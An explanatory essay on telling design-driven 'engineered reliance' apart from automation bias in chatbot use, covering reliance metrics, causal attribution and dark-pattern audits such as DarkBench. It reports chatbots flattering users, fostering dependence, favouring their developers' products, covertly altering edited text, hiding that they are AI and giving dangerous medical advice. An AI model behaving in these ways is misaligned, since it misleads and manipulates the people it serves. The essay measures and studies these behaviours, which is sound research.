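# Distinguishing engineered reliance from automation bias in assessments of conversational AI

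## What over-reliance, automation bias and engineered reliance mean

People use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for homework, code, health worries and company, and some rely on them more than they should. Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice and overlook contrary information, which psychologists described among pilots long before modern chatbots. The product itself may also contribute, since users may defer more to a chatbot that sounds warm, agrees readily and shows no doubt than to a plainer one. Evaluators, regulators and courts have to decide how much each contributes, and a single case is rarely enough to tell.

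A medical case from 2025 shows the difficulty. Live Science reported in *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* that a 60-year-old man consulted ChatGPT before changing his diet, then bought sodium bromide online and ate it in place of table salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* gives his bromide level as 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal range of 0.9 to 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital.

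One reading attributes the mistake mainly to the man. He had studied nutrition at college, as Illingworth notes in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (2026), and could have looked the compound up, yet he thought the idea sound enough to try on himself. Another reading attributes it mainly to the product. The Jerusalem Post reports that ChatGPT proposed the swap without a specific health warning, and a fluent answer with no warning gives a reader little reason to check it. Both readings fit the limited facts. The doctors who published the case never obtained the chat logs, so nobody has shown how friendly or certain the answer sounded.

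Better records would not resolve this by themselves. A Florida man sued OpenAI in July 2026 over medical advice that he says nearly killed him (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). According to Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* (2026), ChatGPT did not urge him to get help for what was an embolism, and instead wrote that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail." That sentence is both warm and certain, but even if every allegation is accurate, the wording cannot show whether he would have gone to hospital after a drier answer.

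### Automation bias

The concept of automation bias comes from research on cockpits. *Automation bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defined it through the errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot using this kind of heuristic, or mental shortcut, relies on the alarm instead of scanning the instruments. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong automated instruction without checking it, or despite instruments that contradict it.

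An early simulator study by Mosier and colleagues shows the second kind. An automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake (described in Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 2026).

Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, tested both kinds of error on 80 students flying simulated flights. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate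 and the aid was not. Yet the group with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the other group. The aid induced automation bias but still helped on balance, which is one reason why advice to stop using such a tool is seldom a good answer.

Researchers disagree about what causes the bias. Some think people follow the aid to save the effort of looking for themselves, and others think people trust the machine too much. Skitka's study lends some support to the first explanation, because the students underestimated the aid's reliability (about 82%, when it was 94%) and still followed its mistakes. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained the bias mainly in terms of attention. They treated it as closely related to complacency, in which operators detect malfunctions less well when a machine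 is in charge than when they work by hand. They found the bias in novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams.

Jovchevski and colleagues address the dispute by distinguishing two forms of automation bias. It is weak when the user never consults readily accessible evidence against the machine's advice, and strong when the user has seen such evidence and follows the machine anyway. As an example of the strong form, they cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples, first alone and then with AI assistance. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates, about 7%, the experts abandoned their own correct judgement for an erroneous one from the AI. They also cite a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues in which the effect of advice depended largely on its label. Among players who had judged their partner very likely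 to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice presented as coming from an AI recommended it. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect. Because a label has no warmth or tone, this is about as close as an experiment comes to showing deference to machines as such.

Under the strict definition, automation bias occurs only when the user has contrary evidence within reach. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, keep that element when they describe users who over-rely on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead defines the term as the tendency to rely too much on AI systems, which makes it a synonym for over-reliance. This looser definition hides whether the user could have checked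 the answer, which matters for chatbots. A pilot can check the autopilot against an altimeter, but a patient at home who asks a chatbot about a symptom may have nothing comparable, in which case accepting a wrong answer would not meet the strict definition.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance means adopting or acting on a system's output, and it becomes over-reliance when it exceeds what the system's accuracy or the user's interests warrant. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers define over-reliance on language models, the systems behind chatbots. The common definition covers adopting an output that is wrong and delegating a task that the user should not have delegated. Both are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude, so a person in a hurry may follow advice without much trusting it.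 Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which people ignore correct advice or avoid a useful system, often after seeing it make a mistake.

Accepting a single wrong answer does not prove over-reliance. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, uses an example from Fok and Weld in which a person who is right 60% of the time consults a system that is right 99.999% of the time, but this time the system is wrong. Following the system was a mistake if graded by outcome, but the right decision if graded by strategy, meaning by what the person could reasonably expect. Grading by strategy suits chatbots better, but it is harder to apply, because the evaluator must know how accurate the system usually is on questions of that type and what the user had reason to believe about it.

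Neither grading works for people who turn to a chatbot for company or comfort, where there may be no right or wrong answer. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys in which 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship, and 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers use them for emotional support or advice. The paper defines emotional reliance as how far people look to an AI for comfort and for help in managing their feelings, and does not treat it as a problem in itself. It becomes over-reliance when it grows compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy, for instance when someone has trouble disengaging or puts the chatbot ahead of other people. That threshold depends on a judgement about what is good for the person, so two careful evaluators could place it differently. People can feel attached to a chatbot without coming close to that threshold.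 Attachment may also make them readier to accept its factual answers, but Ibrahim and colleagues list that link as a matter for future research.

### What conversation adds to older decision aids

Students could check the short messages from Skitka's monitoring aid against a gauge, but checking a chatbot's paragraphs takes more work. Passi and colleagues report that users often treat the fluency, length and speed of an answer as signs of its accuracy, though none of them is. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is easy but can also mislead users, because language models often apologise and abandon correct answers.

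Chatbots also ask follow-up questions and express sympathy, and Ibrahim and colleagues describe how such human-like behaviour shapes users' impressions of a system's competence and trustworthiness. Citations, structured responses and assertive phrasing make chatbots' answers look expert. Because these answers can be partly right, it is harder to tell whether a user has relied on them. A user may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, or keep the plan but change the details. Formal measures that count accepted and rejected advice have no obvious way to classify either case.

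The main difference is that an engineer chooses the wording of a cockpit alert, whereas a chatbot's behaviour comes partly from training on human approval. People rate candidate answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that this process can amplify sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or affirm users when that is not warranted, and that raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct. If people defer to confidence when they rate answers, training will tend to make the chatbot more confident. Its certainty is then a property of the design, even if no developer chose it.

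### Engineered reliance as a working definition

Researchers have no settled term for the share of over-reliance that comes from design. "Engineered reliance" is a working label for the part that would disappear if the same people used a feasible alternative design, called the reference design. Suppose 40 of 100 users accept a wrong dosage from a chatbot with a warm and certain manner, and 25 of the same 100 would accept it from a version with the same content but a neutral manner. Engineered reliance is then 15 users in 100. The other 25 are not all cases of automation bias, since some may have been in a hurry or unable to check.

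The definition's comparison holds the people fixed because users differ. Bengio and colleagues note studies in which existing vulnerabilities drive heavier AI use, so a product with many dependent users may have attracted them rather than made them dependent. The comparison should also hold the error fixed. When Illingworth put the salt question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the bromide mistake. This is an improvement in accuracy, but it does not show whether people would check the next wrong answer more carefully. The definition counts only excess reliance, so it excludes a design that leads people to accept more correct answers but no more wrong ones.

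The older cockpit experiments do not measure engineered reliance, which requires comparing one version of a system with another. Skitka compared an aid with no aid, which isolates the effect of having automation at all. The two ideas still overlap, because design can affect reliance through automation bias. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the bias tends to grow when an aid recommends specific actions instead of only supporting analysis, and when it does not indicate its confidence in each case.

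That overlap reveals the definition's weak point, which is that the estimate of engineered reliance depends on the reference design. The estimate may be small when an assistant is compared with a version without flattery, but large when it is compared with a version that makes users write down their own answer first. In the second comparison, part of the difference would be ordinary human deference that the extra step suppresses. A figure for engineered reliance means little unless the evaluator states whether the comparison measures the effect of adding a feature that encourages reliance or of leaving out a safeguard against it.

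### Cause, intent and responsibility

Arguments about chatbots often confuse three questions: what caused the reliance, whether anyone intended it, and who is responsible for it. The working definition of engineered reliance concerns only the cause. Intent is a separate question because a company may try to keep people talking and fail, while training on approval can produce reliance that nobody intended. Dark patterns are designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, usually to the provider's benefit. They suggest intent, but the test of cause is the same for them as for an accident of training.

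Responsibility depends on further facts, including what each party could have known and done. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that an operator who never checks an automated cue in a high-stakes setting is plausibly negligent, because the role carries a duty of care. They make an exception when workload or design makes the contrary evidence practically inaccessible. The argument fits pilots and radiologists much better than a person asking about salt at home, who has no professional role and no training in cross-checking a machine. The Jerusalem Post quoted OpenAI as responding to the bromide case by saying that, under its terms, ChatGPT is not a substitute for professional advice. That term is relevant to who should answer for the harm, but it doesn't explain why the man believed what he did.

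The cause still matters most for choosing a remedy. A problem that lies mainly in design calls for changing the product, while one that is mainly automation bias naturally suggests training users. The EU's AI Act leans towards training when it asks for human overseers of high-risk systems to remain aware of the bias. Training has a mixed record, though. In a second experiment, Skitka explained the two kinds of error to some participants and told them how to avoid them. They made 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary instructions, but no fewer omission errors. Ordering people to verify, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction, made no significant difference to either kind of error. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias.

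Those results came from laboratory participants who had accurate gauges to check, whereas chatbot users have less to check against and less reason to try. Changes to the product can therefore be worth making even when the cause is human, so a diagnosis of automation bias does not excuse a developer from considering the design. Passi and colleagues cite an experiment in which opening answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced over-reliance without eliminating it. A diagnosis of engineered reliance is the stronger claim that the product produces more misplaced reliance than a feasible alternative would, and it needs evidence of that difference.

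## How reliance is measured and divided between design and user

An evaluator needs a way to count misplaced reliance before showing that one design produces more of it than another. Most available methods come from experiments on simple decision aids, in which a program recommends one of a few answers and a person makes the final choice. These methods record how people respond to right and wrong advice but not why, so attributing part of the result to the design requires another comparison.

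### Counting right and wrong switches

Studies usually measure reliance by having a participant answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and then keep or change the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how appropriately people rely on AI and found that 20 used this kind of procedure. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, keep only the four in which the first answer and the advice disagree. When the two agree and the participant keeps that answer, researchers can't tell whether the participant relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

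The table below shows the four outcomes, with invented numbers for 100 disagreements on yes-or-no questions.

| | User switches to the advice | User keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right (60 cases) | Correct AI reliance: 50 | Under-reliance: 10 |
| First answer right, advice wrong (40 cases) | Over-reliance: 20 | Correct self-reliance: 20 |

Schemmer and colleagues derive two measures from this count. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that users fix after correct advice, here 50 out of 60, or 83%. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of correct first answers that users keep despite wrong advice, here 20 out of 40, or 50%. A user who accepts all advice scores 100% on RAIR and zero on RSR, and a user who rejects all advice scores the reverse.

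*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses a simpler measure, the switch fraction, which can obscure this difference. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the system's answer. The switch fraction is 70% in the table, but it would also be 70% for someone who followed correct advice all 60 times and wrong advice only 10 times, and who therefore over-relied half as often.

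One measure can also change without the other. Schemmer and colleagues asked about 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict. With these explanations, people accepted more correct advice, and RAIR rose from about 30% to 39%. They did not clearly accept more wrong advice, since RSR was 72% without explanations and 69% with them, which is not a significant difference.

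In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice, but their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The gain is not evidence that people became better at telling right advice from wrong. If a system is usually right, people will make more correct decisions by following it more often, so an evaluator who looks only at final accuracy could miss a design that makes people less critical.

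RAIR and RSR exclude cases where the user and the AI initially agree, which is a particular problem with chatbots. When a sycophantic chatbot confirms a mistaken belief, neither measure includes the case, even though the user may become more certain and less likely to check elsewhere. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed take an older approach that would count this case as over-reliance, because the user ends up with the AI's wrong answer. But that approach also counts errors the user might have made without any AI. Recording people's confidence before and after the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did, would be one way to detect the effect of false confirmation.

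### How often people follow the AI, and when

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of over-reliance leads to contradictions. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI would have done alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. But when researchers sort the errors in these experiments, they find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should have followed it less.

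Their framework treats the person's own first answer and the AI's answer as two recommendations, between which the person then chooses. The reliance level is the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two differ:

reliance level = Pr(final choice = AI's answer, given that AI's answer ≠ own answer)

In the invented table this is 70%, the same as the switch fraction. Whether 70% is too high depends on what an ideal user would have done. Guo and colleagues imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case, and picks the one with the better expected payoff. This ideal user's average score is the rational benchmark (R), and their reliance level is the appropriate one. Over-reliance means following the AI more often than the ideal user would, and under-reliance means following it less often. This is a formal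 way to grade reliance by strategy instead of by outcome.

The framework's lower reference point is the rational baseline (R₀), the score from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is higher. The difference between R₀ and R is the most that a person's judgement can add, and the framework expresses every loss as a fraction of that difference.

The last step divides the gap between the ideal score and the real participants' score (B). Guo and colleagues calculate the best score available to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did, but in the best-chosen cases. Calling this score Rₘ, they define two losses:

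reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

The invented table illustrates the calculation if each right answer earns one point. An ideal user, who can always tell which answer is right, follows the AI 60 times and scores 100. Always following the AI scores 60, so judgement can add at most 40 points. The real users score 70, from 50 correct switches and 20 correct refusals. If they still followed the AI 70 times but chose the cases well, they would accept all 60 right answers and only 10 wrong ones, and score 90. Reliance loss is the 10 points between 90 and the ideal 100, or 25% of the possible 40. Discrimination loss is the 20 points between 70 and 90, or 50%. These users follow the AI somewhat too often, but they lose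 more points by following it in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test with an AI's help. The original paper suggested that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from poor discrimination between cases where they should have followed the AI and cases where they should not have.

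In another reanalysis, of Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that an ideal user would have gained almost nothing from their judgement. This implies that as a chatbot becomes more accurate, the appropriate reliance level approaches 100%, and a user who follows it nearly every time no longer counts as over-relying, even though they still accept its remaining errors. The framework can partly allow for this because it works in payoffs, so an evaluator can assign a much larger penalty to a wrong dosage than to a wrong film date.

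Reliance loss and discrimination loss classify errors by type, not cause, so the first should not automatically be attributed to the designer and the second to the user. A chatbot that sounds certain about everything could increase both losses, because it may lead people to follow it too often and it deprives them of a cue for telling its good answers from its bad ones. A tired user could also increase both, even with a carefully designed system. Guo and colleagues note that discrimination loss can come from misjudging either the AI's accuracy or one's own, and they leave separating these causes to future work.

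To find the cause of a loss, researchers have to change something and see whether the loss shrinks. Guo and colleagues' third reanalysis covers an experiment that included such a change. Fogliato and colleagues asked participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, showing some the AI's prediction along with the question and requiring others to answer first. Those who answered first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Having participants answer before they see the AI's prediction, as most studies do, is therefore itself a design feature that affects reliance. Chatbots seldom ask users to commit to an answer before showing them one, so experiments with this procedure may understate over-reliance in ordinary use.

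### The effect of changing the design

The causal question needs separate notation. Let O(d, u) be the over-reliance of a group of users u under a design d, measured for instance as the percentage of wrong answers that they accept. If d₁ is the design under test and d₀ is the reference design, then

O(d₁, u) = O(d₀, u) + [O(d₁, u) − O(d₀, u)]

The term in square brackets is the design effect, or engineered reliance. In the dosage example from the previous section, it is 15 users in 100. The 25 who would accept the wrong answer under either version reflect both the users' own contribution and any reliance the reference design induces. The equation is true by arithmetic, but it is informative only if the users and the errors are the same for both versions, which usually means assigning people to the versions at random.

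Responsibility for over-reliance often can't be split into percentages, such as 40% for the product and 60% for its users. An invented example shows why. Suppose that a chatbot gives the same wrong answers in either a plain or a warm, confident manner, and that some users already trust machines more than others do. They accept the following shares of the wrong answers.

| | Plain design | Warm, confident design |
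|---|---|---|
| Low-trust users | 20% | 25% |
| High-trust users | 40% | 65% |

High-trust users of the warm design accept 65% of wrong answers, 45 percentage points more than low-trust users of the plain design. The warm design alone adds 5 of those points, which is its effect on low-trust users. High trust alone adds 20, the difference between the two groups under the plain design. The other 20 appear only when high trust and the warm design are combined.

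Those 20 joint points could be attributed to either cause. If the company removed the warm manner, acceptance among high-trust users would fall from 65% to 40%, a drop of 25 points. If something made these users as wary as the low-trust group, acceptance would fall from 65% to 25%, a drop of 40 points. The two drops add up to 65 points, although there are only 45 to explain, because each includes the joint points.

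Epidemiologists know that the shares of a disease due to different causes can add up to more than 100%, because one case can have several causes. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) use hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer: 1 case per 100,000 person-years among people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink, and 12 among those who do both. Among people who do both, smoking accounts for 75% of cases and alcohol for 67%. Rothman and Greenland also describe a dispute over an estimate that up to 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left for work. Rothman and Greenland call this fallacious because the total has no upper limit. A company would make the same mistake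 if it showed that automation bias contributes to most over-reliance on its chatbot and concluded that the design can contribute little.

A flaw in a system can also make a human bias worse, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) showed in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. They studied 46 people who diagnosed fictitious patients with help from an AI, and found that two biases reinforced each other: the AI's, which came from training on too many dengue cases, and people's own tendency to overlook how rare a disease is. The study was small, and the AI's bias lay in its predictions rather than its manner.

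Evaluators who need shares that add up to the total can use a Shapley average, a method from game theory. It averages the reduction from removing each cause over every possible order of removal. In the example, removing the warm manner cuts 25 points if it is removed first and 5 if it is removed after trust, for an average of 15. Removing trust cuts 40 points if it is removed first and 20 if it is removed second, for an average of 30. The two averages add up to 45, the reduction from removing both. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, average over removal orders in the same way to divide the burden of stroke among risk factors such as smoking and high blood pressure.

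The figure of 15 is hard to interpret because it averages two different effects. Removing the warm manner would reduce acceptance by 25 points among high-trust users and by 5 points among low-trust users. The average also depends on a convention that gives equal weight to each order in which the factors could be added. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* uses Shapley values to compare barriers that people face when they contest automated decisions, and describes the results as an allocation under its model, "not as a causal claim".

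Even the size of the joint effect depends on how one measures it. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for reporting health research, explains that researchers can compare risks by differences or by ratios. On the difference scale, the joint effect in the example is 20 percentage points. On the ratio scale, the warm manner multiplies low-trust users' acceptance by 1.25 and high trust doubles acceptance under the plain design, so the expected acceptance with both is 50%. The observed 65% exceeds that by only 15 points. If the observed acceptance had been exactly 50%, there would have been no interaction on the ratio scale but a 5-point interaction on the difference scale.

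Percentage shares are therefore not unique when causes interact, but the effect of changing the design is well defined once the evaluator has specified the reference design and the users. The effect varies with the mix of users. In the example, replacing the warm design saves 7 points on average if 10% of users have high trust, and 21 if 80% do. Rothman and Greenland make the general point that a cause's strength depends on how common its complementary causes are in the population. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used laypeople or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, so estimates from these samples may not apply to people who have chosen a companion chatbot because they are lonely.

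A warm chatbot may also create trust over weeks of conversation, whereas the example treats trust as something users bring with them. Ferguson and colleagues face a similar problem with stroke, because diet affects stroke risk partly by changing blood pressure. If the warm design makes a user with low trust more trusting, the whole rise from 20% to 65% is an effect of the design, including the part that looks like a trait of the user. Evaluators should therefore measure trust before people use the chatbot, because adjusting for trust measured afterwards would remove part of the effect they want to estimate.

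The design effect is also an average over a group. If the warm manner never makes anyone more sceptical, then of every 65 wrong answers that high-trust users accept from the warm version, they would have rejected 25 from the plain version. The data do not show which 25, so even a good experiment gives only a probability that the design caused any one person's mistake.

### Choosing the reference design

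Every estimate of the design effect depends on what the evaluator compared the design with. Rothman and Greenland retell an example about yellow shanks, a trait that certain strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and considers it genetic. A farmer who owns only that strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, attributes it to diet. Both observe correctly, but each can detect only the cause that varies on their own farm. Similarly, a researcher who gives one chatbot to many kinds of people will mostly find differences between users, while one who tests many chatbots on similar people will mostly find differences between designs.

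The broadest comparison is between people with the AI and people without it, as in Skitka's flight simulations. It measures the combined effect of deference to automation, the system's accuracy and every feature of its design, so it can show whether a product does more harm than good but cannot isolate the effect of the product's conversational manner. People without the AI cannot accept its wrong answers, so the evaluator has to count instead how often they reach the same wrong answers by themselves.

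Static text is a narrower comparison. If one group reads an answer on a web page and another receives the same answer from a chatbot, the difference reflects the conversation, including any follow-up questions and expressions of sympathy. If people follow the same advice more readily when they believe it comes from a machine than from a human adviser, as in the trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran, that points to automation bias and is little evidence about any particular product.

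The most direct way to test claims about warmth, flattery or confidence is to compare the chatbot with one that gives the same information in a neutral manner. Keeping the information the same is difficult, because training a model to be warmer may also make it more agreeable or less accurate, and the comparison then measures all these changes together. Using the previous version of the product has one advantage over building an alternative, which is that the company has already shown it could offer that version. But an update usually changes many things at once, and if the earlier version was already sycophantic, a small difference between the two would not rule out engineered reliance in either.

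Each of these alternatives influences reliance, because any answer has a length, a tone and a degree of certainty. Ibrahim and colleagues report that people take plain statements with no sign of doubt as confident assertions, so a chatbot's answers still sound confident after the confident phrases are removed. Adding expressions of doubt is also a design choice, and it may lead people to ignore good answers.

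An evaluator should therefore check what the reference design does to right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose that curt wording in the first invented example halved the wrong switches from 20 to 10 but also cut the right ones from 50 to 30. Users would over-rely less and still do worse overall, with 60 right answers instead of 70. A company could fairly object to that comparison. Its objection would be weaker if the alternative reduced the wrong switches and left the right ones almost unchanged. (Courts face a related question when they ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available.)

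No single reference design is correct, so it makes sense to test more than one and report which design each result is compared with. If a warm chatbot produces more over-reliance than each of a neutral version, its own predecessor and a static page, the finding does not depend much on the choice of reference design.

### Conversations without a first answer or a right one

The four-way count requires a recorded first answer and a known right answer, and ordinary chatbot use often provides neither. Someone who asks about a rash may have no opinion beforehand, or may form one during the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's influence can build up over many turns, partly through the way it frames the problem, so there may be no single moment when the user accepts or rejects advice. Researchers could ask users for a first answer, but Fogliato and colleagues' experiment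 suggests that this would also change the behaviour under study.

Random assignment lets an evaluator estimate the design effect without recording people's first answers. If chance decides which version of the chatbot people use, the groups should start with similar opinions on average, so the difference in how many end up with a planted wrong answer estimates that effect. The evaluator can also add a group without a chatbot to estimate how many people would have reached that answer anyway. RAIR and RSR still cannot be calculated, because they require each person's first answer.

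Partial acceptance is harder to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much a user's text changes between the first draft and the final version, or how closely each sentence resembles the chatbot's output. These measures show reliance but not necessarily over-reliance, since the adopted sentences may be better than the ones they replaced. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people click on sources or ask follow-up questions. A drop in checking under one design would be a warning sign, particularly if people check wrong answers as rarely as right ones.

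*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that questions about personal and moral advice may have no right answer to plant or check. For such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues propose defining over-reliance by outcome, as relying on the chatbot and failing to achieve the desired result. The outcome may take weeks to become clear. This standard can't separate bad advice from bad luck in one person's case, since someone can follow sensible advice about a job interview and still not get the job. In a large randomised comparison, luck should even out between the groups.

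An experiment can show that a warm design makes more users follow a chatbot's advice to leave a partner. To call that increase over-reliance, an assessor must also judge that those users gave the advice too much weight.

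## Audits of chatbot behaviour for dark patterns and sycophancy

In an audit, researchers send prompts to a chatbot, classify its replies and report how often a behaviour such as flattery appears. This requires only the chatbot, whereas comparing how people behave under two designs takes participants, time and a second version of the chatbot. Audits are good evidence about the product, but they involve no users, so they don't show how people respond to it. Writers still often cite the results as evidence that chatbots manipulate people.

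### From web pages to conversation

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps, such as subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In 2018 Gray and colleagues sorted these tricks into five strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns on 11% of about 11,000 shopping websites. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites this result as a forerunner of chatbot audits. Mathur and colleagues also described attributes that different tricks share. A design is covert if it hides its influence from users, deceptive if it creates false beliefs, asymmetric if it makes one choice easier or more prominent than another, and restrictive if it removes choices.

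Some of these attributes apply to conversation more readily than others. Deception applies directly, since a chatbot can claim to have feelings or a childhood. Covertness may be stronger in a chat than on a web page, because slanted advice looks like any other advice and the user has no neutral version to compare it with. A chatbot can create asymmetry through wording rather than button size, for example by praising its developer's product at length and dismissing a rival in one sentence. Restriction mostly does not apply, because the user can type anything or close the window. The closest equivalent is a companion app that answers a goodbye with a plea to stay.

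*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 patterns from Brignull's list with its own categories for chatbots. Its categories cover four of the 16 (disguised adverts, nagging, sneaking and trick wording) and partly cover another three. The remaining nine include hidden costs, preselected options and fake urgency. Most of the nine involve billing or screen layout, so an audit of a chatbot's text would miss them even if the surrounding app used them.

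### DarkBench

DarkBench is a set of 660 prompts covering six categories of dark pattern. Kran and colleagues described each pattern, wrote prompts by hand to provoke it, used language models to generate more in the same style, and reviewed the generated prompts. In a typical user-retention prompt, someone who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to asks the chatbot to be a friend. In a sneaking prompt, the user asks it to correct the grammar of an opinion, to test whether it also changes the meaning.

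Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral answered each prompt once. Three of the 14 then judged all 9,240 answers, including their own. The table gives the average rate across the 14 models according to each judge.

| Category | What the judges looked for | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 15% | 19% | 29% |
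| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | 49% | 73% | 77% |
| Sycophancy | Untruths that reinforce the user's beliefs | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| Anthropomorphization | Presenting itself as a person | 18% | 40% | 35% |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous content | 56% | 50% | 55% |
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while editing it | 49% | 66% | 79% |
| Average | | 32% | 43% | 48% |

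The best-known result, that dark patterns appeared in 48% of cases, matches the strictest judge's figures. The most lenient judge found them in 32% of the same answers. The ranking of the models varied less between judges than the rates did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate according to every judge, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest or tied for it. Three people also labelled a sample of 1,680 answers. Their agreement with the judges was good overall, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 to 0.75 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa was only 0.42 to 0.56 for sneaking, and it fell to 0.27 for sycophancy with Gemini as judge.

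Kran and colleagues wrote DarkBench's prompts to provoke manipulative behaviour, so its figure of "roughly half" cannot support the claim in *AI Watchdog* (2026) that such behaviour is common. A model could also learn to favour its developer's products from its training data without anyone intending it, so the models' answers cannot support Kran and colleagues' statement that some models "are explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

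### Audits of current models

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a design code with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. In *EUDAIMONIA*, they checked replies from 26 models, including four released in September 2026, against nine of the code's requirements. Under the code, a chatbot should not hide that it is an AI, invent a personal life, express feelings, flatter users, defer to them when they are wrong, or offer itself as a replacement for human company. It should also avoid "engagement hooks", which prolong a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for.

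The 969 prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Of these, 322 are real opening messages and 647 are rewritten versions of real messages. xAI's Grok-3 violated 67.3% of the checks. Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, violated 13.8%, the lowest rate. GPT-6-Astra violated 19.2% and Claude-Opus-5.5 violated 28.6%, while the DeepSeek and Qwen models stayed at around 60%.

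A model with a low total can still have a serious weakness. When users showed signs of treating the chatbot as a real person, Grok-4.7 failed to disclose that it was an AI in 53.1% of the relevant checks, and GPT-6-Astra failed in 58.9%. Opening messages can also be a poor guide to longer conversations. Claude-Opus-4.7 ranked fifth on opening messages but 11th in conversations of two to five turns, mainly because it became more flattering and imitated casual human speech more often.

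Huang and colleagues searched about 1.4 million English messages for ones that provoked violations, and included a check only if an older model had failed it. This selection makes differences between models easier to see. It also means that these rates don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter the behaviour either.

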